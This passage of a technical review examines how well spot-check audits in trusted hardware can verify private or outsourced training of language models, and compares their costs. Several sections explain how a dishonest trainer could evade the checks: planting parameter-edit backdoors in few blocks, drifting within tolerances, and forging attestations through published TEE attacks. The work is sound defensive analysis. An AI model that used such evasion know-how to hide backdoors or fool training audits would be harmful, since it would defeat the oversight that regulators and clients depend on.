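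Fifty false steps on the duplicate-question task would raise $\varepsilon$ by only about 0.5 percent if each averaged over all 363,846 records. Narrower averages raise it more. With 100,000 contributions the increase is about 9 percent, and with 10,000, $\varepsilon$ is 4.4 times its declared value. Ge and colleagues present this calculation as an illustration, because a gradient can depend on many people and still depend heavily on one of them. A forged gradient that steers towards a non-private model could depend heavily on one person if that model has memorised their record.

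The reply also does not cover trainers with other aims. An employee or intruder who controls the GPU might be unable to copy the records out of the building, but could hide one in a model that the company is about to publish. A company that is allowed to share a certified model with a partner, but not the data, could use the model to pass on information about particular people. In both cases the certificate would help the trainer by making the model look safe to release.

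A trainer can also deviate through carelessness, without any motive. A program that never clips long gradients would fail an audit quickly, because the error would recur throughout the run. A bug that affects only a few steps would probably go undetected, and it could expose the few people whose records were in those batches.

Differential privacy is meant to protect every individual whatever anyone's motives are, so an argument about what a rational company would do gives a regulator weaker grounds for confidence. That argument may be enough if the main worry is that companies will leave out the noise to get better models, but it does not show that the finished model has the declared $\varepsilon$.

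### Do results from convex optimization carry over?

Ge and colleagues cite *Distributed Learning with Adversarial Gradient Perturbations* (Sangsiri and Tao, 2026) as an analogy for the effect of their length check. In that paper, a server minimises a function using gradients reported by others. Each report may be wrong by up to a distance $e$, in whatever direction does the most damage. The function is convex and smooth, and the server knows that the best solution lies within a distance $R$ of its starting point.

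Sangsiri and Tao prove that the server can always get within $5eR$ of the lowest possible value, and that no method can guarantee a gap smaller than $eR/2$. To prove the lower limit, they use two mirror-image valleys with lowest points at $-R$ and $+R$ and slopes no steeper than $e$. An adversary can report a slope of zero everywhere, which is within the allowed error for both valleys. The server then has no information about which valley it is in, so it may end up on the wrong side.

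A trainer could do the same on unchecked steps in Ge and colleagues' protocol, where the length check doesn't prevent it from replacing any gradient with zero or reversing it. Sangsiri and Tao note that effective optimization requires errors much smaller than the gradients, a condition that tolerated deviations may meet but full deviations don't.

Ge and colleagues argue that their trainer is weaker than this adversary because it can cheat on only a few steps. Gösgens and Van Parys (2025) take such a limit into account in *Subgradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Functions with Adversarial Errors*. Their adversary has an error budget for the whole run. The squared lengths of its errors may add up to at most $\gamma^2$, and it chooses which steps to put them in. With the usual step sizes, the worst-case gap grows at least with the square of $\gamma$. With step sizes designed for the budget,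 the guaranteed gap is at most $1 + \gamma/L$ times the gap without errors, where $L$ is the greatest length of an honest gradient.

If RoBERTa training were a convex problem of this kind with $L = C$, its whole deviation budget would correspond to $\gamma \approx 0.23C$ and would raise the guaranteed gap by at most 23 percent. Fifty gradients at the maximum distance of $2C$ would give $\gamma \approx 14C$ and multiply that gap by up to 15.

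These theorems limit how much an adversary can worsen the loss. They do not limit what a trainer gains by leaving out privacy noise, which is a model that fits the data better than the rules allow. They also do not prevent a trainer from hiding a record or a backdoor in a model with normal loss.

The same problem arises in theory that does not assume convexity. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Perturbed Forward-Backward Passes* (Kong, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) bounds the average squared length of the true gradient during training, which is small once training has settled. If $M$ steps have errors of length up to $D$, the main extra term in the bound is at most $3MD^2/T$. With about $\sqrt{T}$ false steps, this term shrinks as fast as the ordinary error as $T$ grows. For the duplicate-question task, $\sqrt{T}$ is about 119, so 50 false steps are few enough. But the bound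 does not rule out a backdoor, because a small gradient shows only that training has settled, and it can settle on a model with a backdoor.

Experiments on neural networks give another reason for caution. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers that were identical except for a small change to one of them. Changing a single parameter at the start was enough to make the two networks end up in different valleys of the loss landscape. The networks became much less sensitive to such changes within the first 0.5 percent of training.

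Fine-tuning, which Ge and colleagues use for their language models, was generally more stable, but this varied by task. For fine-tuned language models, Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation between the distance between two models' parameters and the height of the loss barrier between them. An auditor therefore can't assume that a small total deviation produces a model that behaves almost the same.

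This sensitivity may be hard for a trainer to exploit in private training. The noise that the TEE adds at each RoBERTa step is more than 100 times as long as the largest tolerated deviation, and the trainer does not know the noise of later steps. The trainer can push the model slightly, but it probably can't predict which valley the model will end up in.

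## What does the auditing cost?

Ge and colleagues timed their audit on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU and a TEE with 64 virtual processors. Their language models took 4.4 to 14.9 percent longer to train at an audit rate of 0.1 than without an audit, and 11.7 to 30.2 percent longer at a rate of 0.15. The largest models were RoBERTa-large and GPT-2 medium, and the researchers trained only small adapters, which are extra parameters added to a model whose other parameters stay fixed.

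The table sets these prices beside the chance of catching a trainer who submits 10 or 50 full deviations.

| | Audit rate | Added training time | 10 false steps | 50 false steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, four runs | 0.10 | 4.4–6.9% | 65% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2, four runs | 0.15 | 11.7–17.7% | 80% | 99.97% |
| RoBERTa, four runs | 0.10 | 10.8–14.9% | 65% | 99.5% |
| RoBERTa, four runs | 0.15 | 24.1–30.2% | 80% | 99.97% |
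| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 13.0% | 18% | 64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 30.6% | 40% | 92% |

Raising the audit rate from 0.10 to 0.15 roughly doubles or triples the added time. The increase barely improves detection of attacks with 50 false steps, because the audit already catches nearly all of them, but it helps more against shorter attacks. Auditing adds relatively more time on CIFAR-10, where even a rate of 0.02 adds 13 percent to the training time.

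The language-model timings cover one pass over the data and exclude start-up. The CIFAR-10 timings come from only 200 steps, with four checks at the lower rate and ten at the higher one. If a separate random draw decided whether to check each step, the number of checks in so few steps would often be quite different, and so would the time.

### Where the time goes

Auditing slows training even at steps that aren't checked, because the GPU must send its gradient to the TEE and wait for the noise seed at every step. When RoBERTa-base trained on duplicate questions at a rate of 0.10, the audit added 84 seconds to a pass of 583 seconds. The GPU spent 47 of those added seconds waiting for seeds, or about 33 milliseconds per step. For GPT-2, this waiting accounts for nearly all of the added time, so checking less often would save little time.

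The exchange is this quick partly because adapters are small. If the trainer updated all 355 million parameters of RoBERTa-large, the GPU would have to send about 1.4 gigabytes per step at 32-bit precision, and the TEE would have to generate noise for every parameter. The measured overheads therefore don't apply to full training.

The percentages also measure time, not money. The trainer has to buy or rent the processors that do the checking, and these are busy for much of the run.

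### When checks arrive faster than the TEE can finish them

The TEE runs its checks in the background, so they delay training only if they pile up. Let $T_{\text{step}}$ be the time for one training step, $T_{\text{check}}$ the time one worker needs for one check, and $n$ the number of workers. On average, each step creates $p$ checks, or $p\,T_{\text{check}}$ seconds of work. During that step the workers can do $n\,T_{\text{step}}$ seconds of work between them. They keep up if

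$$n \ge \frac{p\,T_{\text{check}}}{T_{\text{step}}}$$

Suppose a step takes half a second, a check takes one worker a minute, and the audit rate is 0.1. Each step creates six seconds of work on average, so the TEE needs 12 workers. With only eight, it takes 0.75 seconds to clear the work from each step, so training slows to that pace and takes 50 percent longer. The auditor could instead lower the rate to about 0.067, which eight workers can just manage. The TEE also needs some spare capacity, because the coins sometimes select several steps in quick succession.

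The condition fails for RoBERTa-large at a rate of 0.20. From Ge and colleagues' figures, one check takes about 560 processor-seconds and one GPU step about 1.2 seconds, so the audit needs about 47 processors at a rate of 0.10 and 93 at 0.20. The TEE has 64, and it pauses training whenever the queue is full. On the duplicate-question task, these pauses came to 62 seconds at 0.10 and 933 seconds at 0.20, in a pass that takes 1,724 seconds without an audit. The GPU's wait for noise seeds grew from 110 to 888 seconds, but mostly because of the same pauses, so the wait and pause times overlap. Even with all 64 processors working on checks, the formula implies that training at 0.20 takes at least 45 percent longer.

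In this situation, Ge and colleagues recommend adding workers instead of checking less. The way the TEE divides its processors also affects the run time. When it ran four checks at once instead of one, each check had fewer processors, the typical check took 29 percent longer, and the whole run took 18 percent longer.

For CIFAR-10, recomputing one batch occupies the entire TEE for about 50 seconds, while a GPU step takes 2.5 seconds, so the TEE can check at most one step in 20 (a rate of 0.05) without delaying training. At a rate of 0.10, training would take at least twice as long. Ge and colleagues did not measure training time at that rate, although their main deviation budget for CIFAR-10 assumes it.

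Under the same condition, faster training hardware raises the relative overhead of auditing. If four GPUs split the RoBERTa-large run perfectly, each step would take a quarter of the time, and the TEE would need about 186 processors at a rate of 0.10. An older, slower GPU has the opposite effect, so the relative overhead could be lower on the machines for which Ge and colleagues designed their system, though they did not test this. The RTX PRO 6000 is a recent GPU with its own TEE, according to *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

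### A faster way to check a matrix product

If each check takes less computation, the same TEE can check more steps. Most of the computation in a training step is matrix multiplication, and a method by Freivalds can test a claimed product without repeating the multiplication. To test whether $AB = C$, the verifier picks a random vector $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$.

For example, suppose a GPU claims that

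$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry should be 50. With $r = (1, 2)$, the verifier gets $Br = (17, 23)$ and $A(Br) = (63, 143)$. The claimed product gives $Cr = (63, 145)$, so the verifier rejects it. With $r = (1, 0)$, $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ would both have been $(19, 43)$, and the verifier would have missed the error.

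For $N \times N$ matrices, the test needs about $3N^2$ multiplications, compared with $N^3$ for the usual way of computing the product. With $N = 1{,}000$, that is three million instead of a billion. A correct product always passes. If the verifier draws each entry of $r$ from a set of $|S|$ values, a wrong product passes with probability at most $1/|S|$, and $k$ independent tests reduce this to $1/|S|^k$. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues state a smaller probability for a whole training step because they multiply the exponent by the number of matrix products in the step, but this would be right only if the GPU had falsified all of them.

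In GINN, the gain was far smaller than these counts suggest, partly because the test speeds up only the matrix products in a training step. On ImageNet pictures, the TEE repeated training steps about 2.2 times as fast with the test for the VGG networks and 1.2 times as fast for the ResNets. For VGG19, the speed rose from 0.29 to 0.63 images per second. On the small CIFAR-10 pictures, the overall gain was between 3 and 41 percent, and the forward pass became slower. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues explain that these matrices are small and mostly fit within the TEE's protected memory, so recomputing them was not very slow even without the test.

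The test also works better with exact arithmetic than with floating-point arithmetic. The proof that it catches errors assumes that a correct product makes the two sides exactly equal. With rounding, the two sides differ slightly even when the GPU follows the computation as specified, so the verifier needs a tolerance, and the probability $1/|S|$ no longer applies to errors within that tolerance.

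The tolerance must be wider than in a direct comparison, because the test adds many entries together. Suppose each entry of a product with 1,000 columns has an independent rounding error of typical size $e$, and the entries of $r$ are randomly $+1$ or $-1$. The error in each entry of $Cr$ is then about $\sqrt{1000}\,e$, or $32e$. If the tolerance is wide enough to allow this error, a dishonest trainer can also change one entry in every row by about $32e$, which a direct comparison would reveal.

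With Freivalds's test, the TEE would also have no distance to add to the ledger, because the test only accepts or rejects each product and a small error in an early layer can grow in later ones. CertiSum's integer products would avoid the rounding problem, but the GPU would have to train in the same integer format.

### GPUs with their own TEE

An owner of GPUs with a trusted execution environment (TEE) can protect the whole computation instead of checking samples of it. Attestation then covers every training step, so no second machine has to recompute anything, and the audit needs no tolerance or deviation budget. NVIDIA introduced this feature with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The older V100 and A100 do not have it.

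How much auditing slows training depends mainly on how much data the GPUs exchange. When several GPUs train one model, they must combine their gradients at every step, usually by passing pieces of the gradient around a ring. With $k$ GPUs, one exchange takes $2(k-1)$ rounds, and in each round every GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. Lee and colleagues estimated the slowdown by emulating the encryption and comparing the result with a real H100. On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average, and for GPT-2 XL it took 41.6 times as long. Training software normally sends gradients in many small bundles. With larger bundles, a GPT-2 XL step took 3.03 times as long.

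The later Blackwell generation does much better. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, from the company Confidential.ai, compares training on eight B200 GPUs with the protection on and off. For a model with 41 billion parameters, the protection lengthened a step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or 13 percent. A model of about 43 billion parameters, in which only some parts are active for each token, slowed by 11 percent. With 8-bit numbers, the first model slowed by 24 percent. The encrypted traffic between GPUs caused the whole slowdown. A job on a single GPU, like those of Ge and colleagues, has no such traffic and should slow down less.

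These measurements cover only one machine with eight GPUs. With the protection on, a GPU can't send data directly to the network card. The data has to pass through the processors on both sides, over an encrypted channel that carries about 10 gigabytes per second. Training across many machines could therefore slow down much more.

The next generation, Rubin, is meant to extend the protected area. NVIDIA describes it as the first TEE to cover an entire rack, and the trade publication StorageReview reports that every connection within the rack is encrypted. Roach (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* that in July 2026 a Rubin rack was running OpenAI workloads in NVIDIA's laboratory.

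### Integrity without secrecy

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler environment than a TEE, called an exclave. Nobody can alter a computation in an exclave, but outsiders may be able to read it. Attackers have often read secrets out of TEEs, and a stolen signing key lets them forge attestations. In an exclave, the hardware keeps the signing key where no software can reach it, so reading everything else in memory does not help attackers forge attestations.

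Guo and colleagues use exclaves for federated learning. Each stage, such as cleaning the data, training on it or averaging the participants' models, produces a signed record with hashes of its input, code and output. An auditor links the records and looks for missing or altered stages. The audit took 19 seconds for 100 participants and 1,000 rounds of training.

The system reduced training throughput by less than 12 percent. For GPT-2 the reduction was just under 10 percent, about 4 points of which came from running in ordinary TEEs. Signing a record took only about 4 milliseconds, and much of the remaining slowdown came from moving models between exclaves.

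Real exclaves would require changes to hardware makers' proprietary designs, so Guo and colleagues emulated them on AMD's existing TEE, with somewhat weaker security. They also trained GPT-2 on H100 GPUs with the built-in protection switched on. Exclaves therefore can't replace spot checks on older GPUs, where nothing protects the computation.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing its data. A trainer could use one to prove that it carried out every step of DP-SGD, and the verifier would not have to trust any chip. But producing the proof takes a lot of computation, and the amount grows with the size of the model and the number of steps. According to Ge and colleagues, a proof can multiply the computation by more than 1,000 even for models with 10 million parameters. RoBERTa-large is about 35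 times larger than that, and even at the same rate, one pass over the duplicate questions would take about 20 days instead of 29 minutes. Guo and colleagues also reject such proofs as impractical for federated learning.

### When spot checks are cheaper

| Method | Steps covered | Training time, relative to no protection |
|---|---|---|
| Spot checks at a rate of 0.10, one GPU, language models | one in ten | 1.04 to 1.15 times |
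| All training in an ordinary processor's TEE, language models | all | 8.0 to 9.2 times |
| Eight Blackwell GPUs with their own TEEs | all | 1.11 to 1.24 times |
| Four GPU TEEs with emulated encryption, GPT-2 XL | all | 3.03 times |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | all | more than 1,000 times |

The rows come from different models and machines, so small differences between them mean little. Still, protecting every step on Blackwell GPUs adds about as much overhead as checking one step in ten, so owners of these GPUs would save little by choosing spot checks.

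Spot checks are cheaper for someone who already owns GPUs without a TEE, since the alternative is to replace them. They may also be cheaper on several Hopper GPUs, if encrypted traffic really triples the training time and the owner has enough processors for the checks. In both cases, spot checks are suitable only if the attack needs many false steps, because affordable audit rates rarely catch a single one. If a trainer needs only one false step to expose a person's record, a GPU with its own TEE is a far cheaper defense.

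## Can a model too large for the trusted hardware be audited?

A TEE that repeats a whole training step needs enough memory for the whole model. The parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training also needs memory for gradients, the optimizer's state and intermediate results. The TEE that Jin and colleagues used could hold 16 gigabytes at most. Their system, AFTUNE, therefore divides the run into pieces that the TEE can repeat one at a time. The TEE normally repeats pieces after the run, using records that the trainer (here a cloud provider) has kept.

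Ge and colleagues used a larger TEE, with 512 gigabytes of memory. Training with AdamW in 32-bit precision takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a TEE of that size could in principle repeat whole steps for models of up to about 30 billion parameters, or fewer once memory is set aside for intermediate results. The auditor would still have to divide larger models.

### A grid of layers and steps

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's output into its own, and these outputs are called activations. AFTUNE groups neighbouring layers and consecutive steps into blocks, by default four layers by eight steps. A run with $L$ layers and $T$ steps, in blocks of $B_L$ layers by $B_S$ steps, has

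$$N = \lceil L/B_L \rceil \times \lceil T/B_S \rceil$$

blocks. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and training it on 2,048 examples in batches of 16 takes 128 steps, so the default grid has 8 × 16 = 128 blocks.

The trainer records only the boundary states, which are the values that cross the edge of a block. Between groups of layers, these are the activations passed forward and the gradients passed back at every step. Between groups of steps, they are the parameters and the optimizer state. The trainer stores these states and sends their hashes to the client. To hash a large array quickly, the GPU splits it into chunks and hashes them in parallel, and the processor then hashes the list of results.

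To check a block:

1. The trainer loads the block's recorded starting parameters, optimizer's state, incoming activations and incoming gradients into the TEE.
2. The TEE hashes them and compares the results with the hashes that the client received during training.
3. It runs the block's layers forwards and backwards and updates their parameters, for each step in the block.
4. It compares its results with the states recorded at the block's other edges. A recorded state $y$ passes if the TEE's own result $\hat y$ satisfies $\lVert \hat y - y\rVert / \lVert y \rVert \le \tau$, where $\tau$ is the tolerance.

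The client learns only the verdict.

### Why the trainer's own hashes can bind it

A matching hash shows only that the trainer has not changed a record since sending the hash. The trainer could have computed the hash from a false record, so the replay has to show whether the record is correct.

Suppose a model has two groups of layers, A and B. The trainer records the activations that pass from A to B, and both blocks use this record. If the record is false, B may still pass, because the TEE starts B's replay from the false values. But A fails, because the TEE runs A's layers on the client's data and gets different activations. To make A pass too, the trainer would have to falsify A's input or its starting parameters. The client holds the input data and can hash it independently. The starting parameters are the result of the previous block, and the same argument applies to that block.

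This chain leads back to the original model. Jin and colleagues require the trainer to publish that model's hash before it signs any fine-tuning contract, so it can't prepare a sabotaged starting point for a particular client. The gradients lead back to the client's labels in the same way. If every block passes, the whole run is therefore correct to within the tolerances, even though the TEE never held the whole model. Blocks that cover the same steps depend on each other, because activations move up through the layers and gradients move down, so the trainer must submit all the hashes for a group of steps together.

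The argument holds only if every block is checked and passes. If the client checks only a sample and misses the one false block, all later blocks can be computed correctly from a sabotaged model and will pass.

### Sampling without replacement

The audits described earlier toss a coin for each step. An AFTUNE client instead picks a fixed number $n$ of the $N$ blocks and never picks the same one twice. If the trainer has corrupted $k$ blocks, all of them escape with probability

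$$P_{\text{evade}} = \frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{N-k-i}{N-i}$$

The first block drawn is clean with probability $(N-k)/N$. One clean block has then left the pool, so the second is clean with probability $(N-k-1)/(N-1)$, and so on. When the client samples a small fraction $\pi = n/N$, the chance of detection is close to the coin-toss formula:

$$P_{\text{det}} \approx 1-(1-\pi)^k \approx 1-e^{-\pi k}$$

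Jin and colleagues give an example in which the trainer has corrupted 100 of 1,000 blocks. A client who samples 1 percent draws ten blocks. The exact formula gives a 65.3 percent chance of detection, and the approximation gives 63.4 percent.

If the trainer corrupts two blocks instead of 100, the same ten draws catch it only 2 percent of the time. To reach 99 percent, the client would have to check 900 of the 1,000 blocks.

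### How few blocks does an attack need?

Corrupting two blocks can be enough to plant a backdoor. Jin and colleagues tried BadEdit and Concept-ROT, which plant backdoors by editing parameters directly. On Llama-3.1-8B, each edit changed four neighbouring layers, or two blocks of two layers each. The replayed results differed so much from the recorded ones that checking either block would easily expose the edit, but the client still has to pick one of them to check.

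Each block covers four layers, so an attacker who could choose which four layers to edit might need to corrupt only one block. Replacing the whole model with another of the same shape changes every layer, so it corrupts at least eight blocks in the default grid for Llama. Skipping work corrupts far more blocks, because a block passes only if somebody has done its computation. A trainer who wants to save half the work has to fake about half the blocks.

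| Attack, in a run of 1,000 blocks | Corrupted blocks | Caught with 1% sampled | Caught with 10% sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor edited into four layers | 2 | 2% | 19% |
| Whole model replaced once | 8 | 8% | 57% |
| Half the computation skipped | 500 | 99.9% | almost always |

Random sampling works well against a trainer who wants to save money but badly against one who wants to plant a backdoor. Ge and colleagues' protocol rules out direct edits, because the TEE keeps its own copy of the model and limits the length of every gradient. In AFTUNE, the trainer applies all the updates itself, and nothing limits how far a false block can move the parameters.

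The client can improve the odds of detection by choosing which blocks to check based on the threat. Jin and colleagues recommend checking the first group of layers at every step to catch poisoned data, and one group at every step to catch a replaced model. With Llama's default grid, either plan means checking one block in eight. The first plan can miss a trainer who changes only the labels, because this corrupts the last group of layers, where the loss is computed. Neither plan reliably finds an edit to a few layers in the middle of the model.

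### Recording, storing and checking

Jin and colleagues found that training on 2,048 examples without AFTUNE took 114.9 seconds for Qwen3-14B, a language model with about 14 billion parameters, and 62.8 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Block (layers × steps) | Added training time | Storage | Check of one block in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
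| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |

Most of the added training time goes into hashing, which stalls the GPU. Recording every step for the whole model instead of using blocks added 64 percent to training time for Qwen and 83 percent for Llama. Checking one such step took more memory than the TEE had.

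These figures are for the simplest optimizer. With AdamW, which stores two extra numbers per parameter, the added time for Llama in 4 × 8 blocks rises from 21 to 33 percent, and checking a block takes 83 seconds instead of 48. Fine-tuning only small adapters lowers the added time to 16 percent for Llama and 13 percent for Qwen. It still requires 115 gigabytes of storage for Llama and 151 for Qwen, because the activations and gradients at the block edges are as large as before.

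Storage grows with the length of the run. For a client who pays for three passes over 100,000 examples, Llama's records in 4 × 8 blocks would fill about 21 terabytes. The trainer can save some of this space by storing the parameters less often and recomputing the missing ones when the client asks for a block. At the extreme, it stores only the hashes and repeats the whole run for the audit, which doubles the GPU work. In both cases, the recomputed values must be identical to the originals down to the last bit, or the hashes will not match. This is feasible on the same hardware with deterministic software. AFTUNE puts layers without a deterministic implementation into separate blocks and stores their parameters more often.

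Checking all 128 blocks of the Llama run would take one TEE about 1.7 hours, roughly 100 times as long as the training took on the GPU. The ratio for Qwen is similar. Checking 1 percent of the blocks therefore takes about as long as the training itself, and checking the 90 percent that would reliably catch a two-block backdoor takes about 90 times as long. Several TEEs can share the work because each check needs only the recorded edges of its own block.

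Larger blocks require less recording, but each check takes longer and needs a wider tolerance because the honest error grows. Jin and colleagues found larger differences between the replayed and recorded parameters as they added layers or steps to a block, because rounding errors build up until the next recorded state. Larger blocks may also help an attacker fit a change into fewer of them.

### Sixteen-bit answers leave too much room

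AFTUNE can also check a finished model's answers using only forward passes. Jin and colleagues tested whether a trainer could change an answer by slightly altering the activations at every block edge. They searched for the smallest alterations that worked and compared them with the error from honest recomputation.

In the 16-bit format BF16, many successful changes were within or near the range of honest errors. A tolerance wide enough for honest answers would also accept manipulated ones, so the check gives no meaningful guarantee. In 32-bit precision (FP32), the honest errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, far below the smallest successful change. The researchers conclude that checks on answers need at least FP32. Standard GPUs support FP32, but a company that serves its model in 16 bits would have to switch to it, which takes twice the memory.

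Training checks worked better, even in BF16. A backdoor or a chosen wrong answer required parameter changes orders of magnitude larger than the honest error, even though each attack had to work on only one example and could change all the parameters at once.

However, the comparison depends on how the auditor measures error. AFTUNE divides the error in the parameters by their norm, and fine-tuning changes parameters only slightly. Suppose a block's parameters have norm 100 and honest training moves them by 0.1. A trainer who skips the update is off by 0.1, a relative error of 0.001. If the tolerance were 0.001, the parameter check would accept a block whose parameters had not changed.

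*SciCheck* (2026) describes a similar audit for a scientist who wants to verify a training run. It measures error as a fraction of the distance the parameters moved during the replayed segment, so skipping the update in the example would give an error of 1, or 100 percent. The scientist sets the tolerance by replaying segments of their own honest run and adding a margin to the largest error.

### Can the tolerances add up?

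Because AFTUNE keeps no ledger, a trainer can spread a change over many blocks. The TEE starts each replay from the recorded parameters, including any deviation the trainer has already introduced, and measures only what the current block adds. Over $J$ consecutive groups of steps, a trainer who always pushes the same way can move the parameters by up to about

$$J\,\tau\,\lVert\theta\rVert$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the length of the parameter vector, and every block passes. Checking all the blocks instead of 1 percent would not help.

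The run for the client with three passes over 100,000 examples is 18,750 steps, or about 2,340 groups of eight. The trainer can complete a backdoor that needs a change 1,000 times the tolerance in less than half the run, but the run is too short for one that needs 10,000 times the tolerance. "Orders of magnitude" could mean either figure. The trainer might also find a more efficient path than a straight line. Jin and colleagues tested one change at a time, not a slow drift like this.

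Yao and colleagues found that small alterations add up to little within a single answer. An attacker who altered every operator of Qwen3-8B, staying within tolerances based on measured errors, closed on average at most about 4 percent of the gap between the model's answer and the one the attacker wanted. In training, though, each small gain carries over to the next step.

*SciCheck* accepts a run if the largest error among the sampled segments is below the tolerance, and it keeps no running total of errors. But if every segment stays within a tolerance of 1 percent, the deviations together can't exceed 1 percent of the total distance that training moved the parameters. That distance can still be large, because training rarely moves the parameters in a straight line.

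A ledger like the one Ge and colleagues use could also limit drift in AFTUNE, with simpler mathematics. Their bound has to hold even if the trainer reacts to earlier checks. If the client samples only after training, the errors are already fixed, so a standard result such as Hoeffding's inequality is enough. Suppose a client samples 100 of 1,000 blocks and finds an average error of a tenth of the tolerance. If the average over the whole run were more than about 0.22 times the tolerance, a sample this low would turn up in at most 5 percent of audits. The client could then limit the total error to about 222 times the tolerance, instead of 1,000 times. As with the existing ledger, this works only if honest errors are well below the tolerance.

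### Auditing during or after the run

When the audit happens after training, the trainer has submitted every hash before the client chooses a block, so it can't react to earlier checks or learn from them where the next ones will fall.

If the client begins auditing during training, the trainer can watch when the TEE is busy and which blocks it requests. A client who often checks the first layers, for example, would reveal that the middle layers are safer to corrupt. Jin and colleagues advise such a client to change strategy often, or to sample uniformly so there is no preference to discover. They recommend auditing after training whenever possible.

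This kind of leak does not help a trainer in the protocol of Ge and colleagues, which audits during training but decides at random, independently for each step, whether to check it. A signal could still reveal the current decision before the submission is final, so Ge and colleagues suggest hiding such signals by padding the TEE's response times or passing checks to a queue.

Auditing during the run finds faults much sooner. At an audit rate of 0.1, a trainer who cheats at every step faces a check after ten steps on average, and the run ends once the TEE reaches that check in its queue. AFTUNE audits after the job is finished, when the client may already be using the model, so all the training after the false block is wasted.

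Besides secrecy, the later audit lets the client check more blocks at any time, for instance after the model has behaved oddly, as long as the trainer keeps the records. In the protocol of Ge and colleagues, the TEE saves the material for a replay only when the coin selects a step, so nobody can replay the other steps later. To save storage, AFTUNE's trainer can also let the client choose blocks at the end of each stage of training and then delete the records of the others. The client then can't check more blocks later, and the trainer sees the choices for each finished stage before it starts the next.

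*SciCheck* has a similar compromise. The trainer commits to its records after each pass over the data, and the random choice of segments for that pass becomes public only after that. A verifier who checks immediately can find a fault in the first pass before the trainer has spent money on the second, and the trainer still can't change the records it has committed to.

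## What must still be trusted?

The detection formula and the deviation budget assume that the TEE runs its program correctly and that the trainer can't learn the result of a coin flip before submitting a gradient. An audit deters cheating only if the trainer also can't repeat it until it passes. Even then, the results apply only to the run and data that the trainer declared.

### A TEE in the suspect's building

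TEE makers protect against a dishonest operator's software, but not against someone who tampers with the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes this limit for SEV-SNP, the TEE that Ge and colleagues used. AMD treats the hypervisor, the software that manages a server's virtual machines, as hostile, but trusts the company that houses the server not to attack the chips. That company usually controls the hypervisor too, and it may be the suspect in a training audit.

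Physical attacks on TEEs have become cheap. In 2025, researchers published WireTap and Battering RAM, which attack SGX, an Intel TEE that protects single programs. Intel acknowledges that both can access the keys that sign attestations. TEE.fail, published that October, works on servers with newer memory. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, TEE.fail can extract cryptographic keys from SEV-SNP and from TDX, Intel's TEE for whole virtual machines.

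*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that affects all three TEEs. An attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to install a device with less than $200 worth of parts. On TDX, the researchers forged an attestation, so that a virtual machine running any program could pass for a trusted one. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on SEV-SNP as more limited.

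A trainer that can forge attestations can evade the random checks by running a program that issues certificates without checking anything. The chance of detection is then zero at any audit rate.

Reading the TEE's memory would also help a cheat, because the master noise seed stays there for the whole run. Outsiders may be able to read the exclaves that Guo and colleagues proposed, so exclaves would not suit this protocol in its present form.

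AMD and Intel say they never promised to stop physical attacks. AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because such attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and both companies repeated it for DDRop. Intel advises anyone who relies on a TEE to understand how well the machine's owner physically protects it. That is reasonable advice for a bank that rents a server in a guarded data centre, but a regulator auditing the data centre's owner can't rely on the owner's guards.

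### Attacks through software

A dishonest host can sometimes break a TEE using only software. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that gives the host full access to memory that SEV-SNP should protect and lets it forge attestations. They had reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software attack on SEV-SNP with the same two results.

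These attacks fall within the vendors' threat model, and AMD released firmware updates against Fabricked. An auditor can read the firmware version in the attestation and reject outdated versions, but this doesn't help with older certificates. At least seven months passed between the report to AMD and the public disclosure of Fabricked. A regulator who accepted a certificate during that time can't tell afterwards whether the trainer knew about the flaw.

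Running all the training on a GPU with its own TEE would remove the need for spot checks, but the verifier would still depend on hardware that the trainer possesses.

### Proving where the machine is

An ordinary attestation shows that a chip is genuine but not where it is. As *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out, an operator can therefore produce a valid attestation while secretly running the work on a machine it can tamper with.

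*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation managing a machine sign a certificate for its processor's unique number. The verifier compares this number with the one in the attestation. This check adds about five milliseconds. Intel offers a similar scheme to owners of its machines, and AMD offers one to cloud companies.

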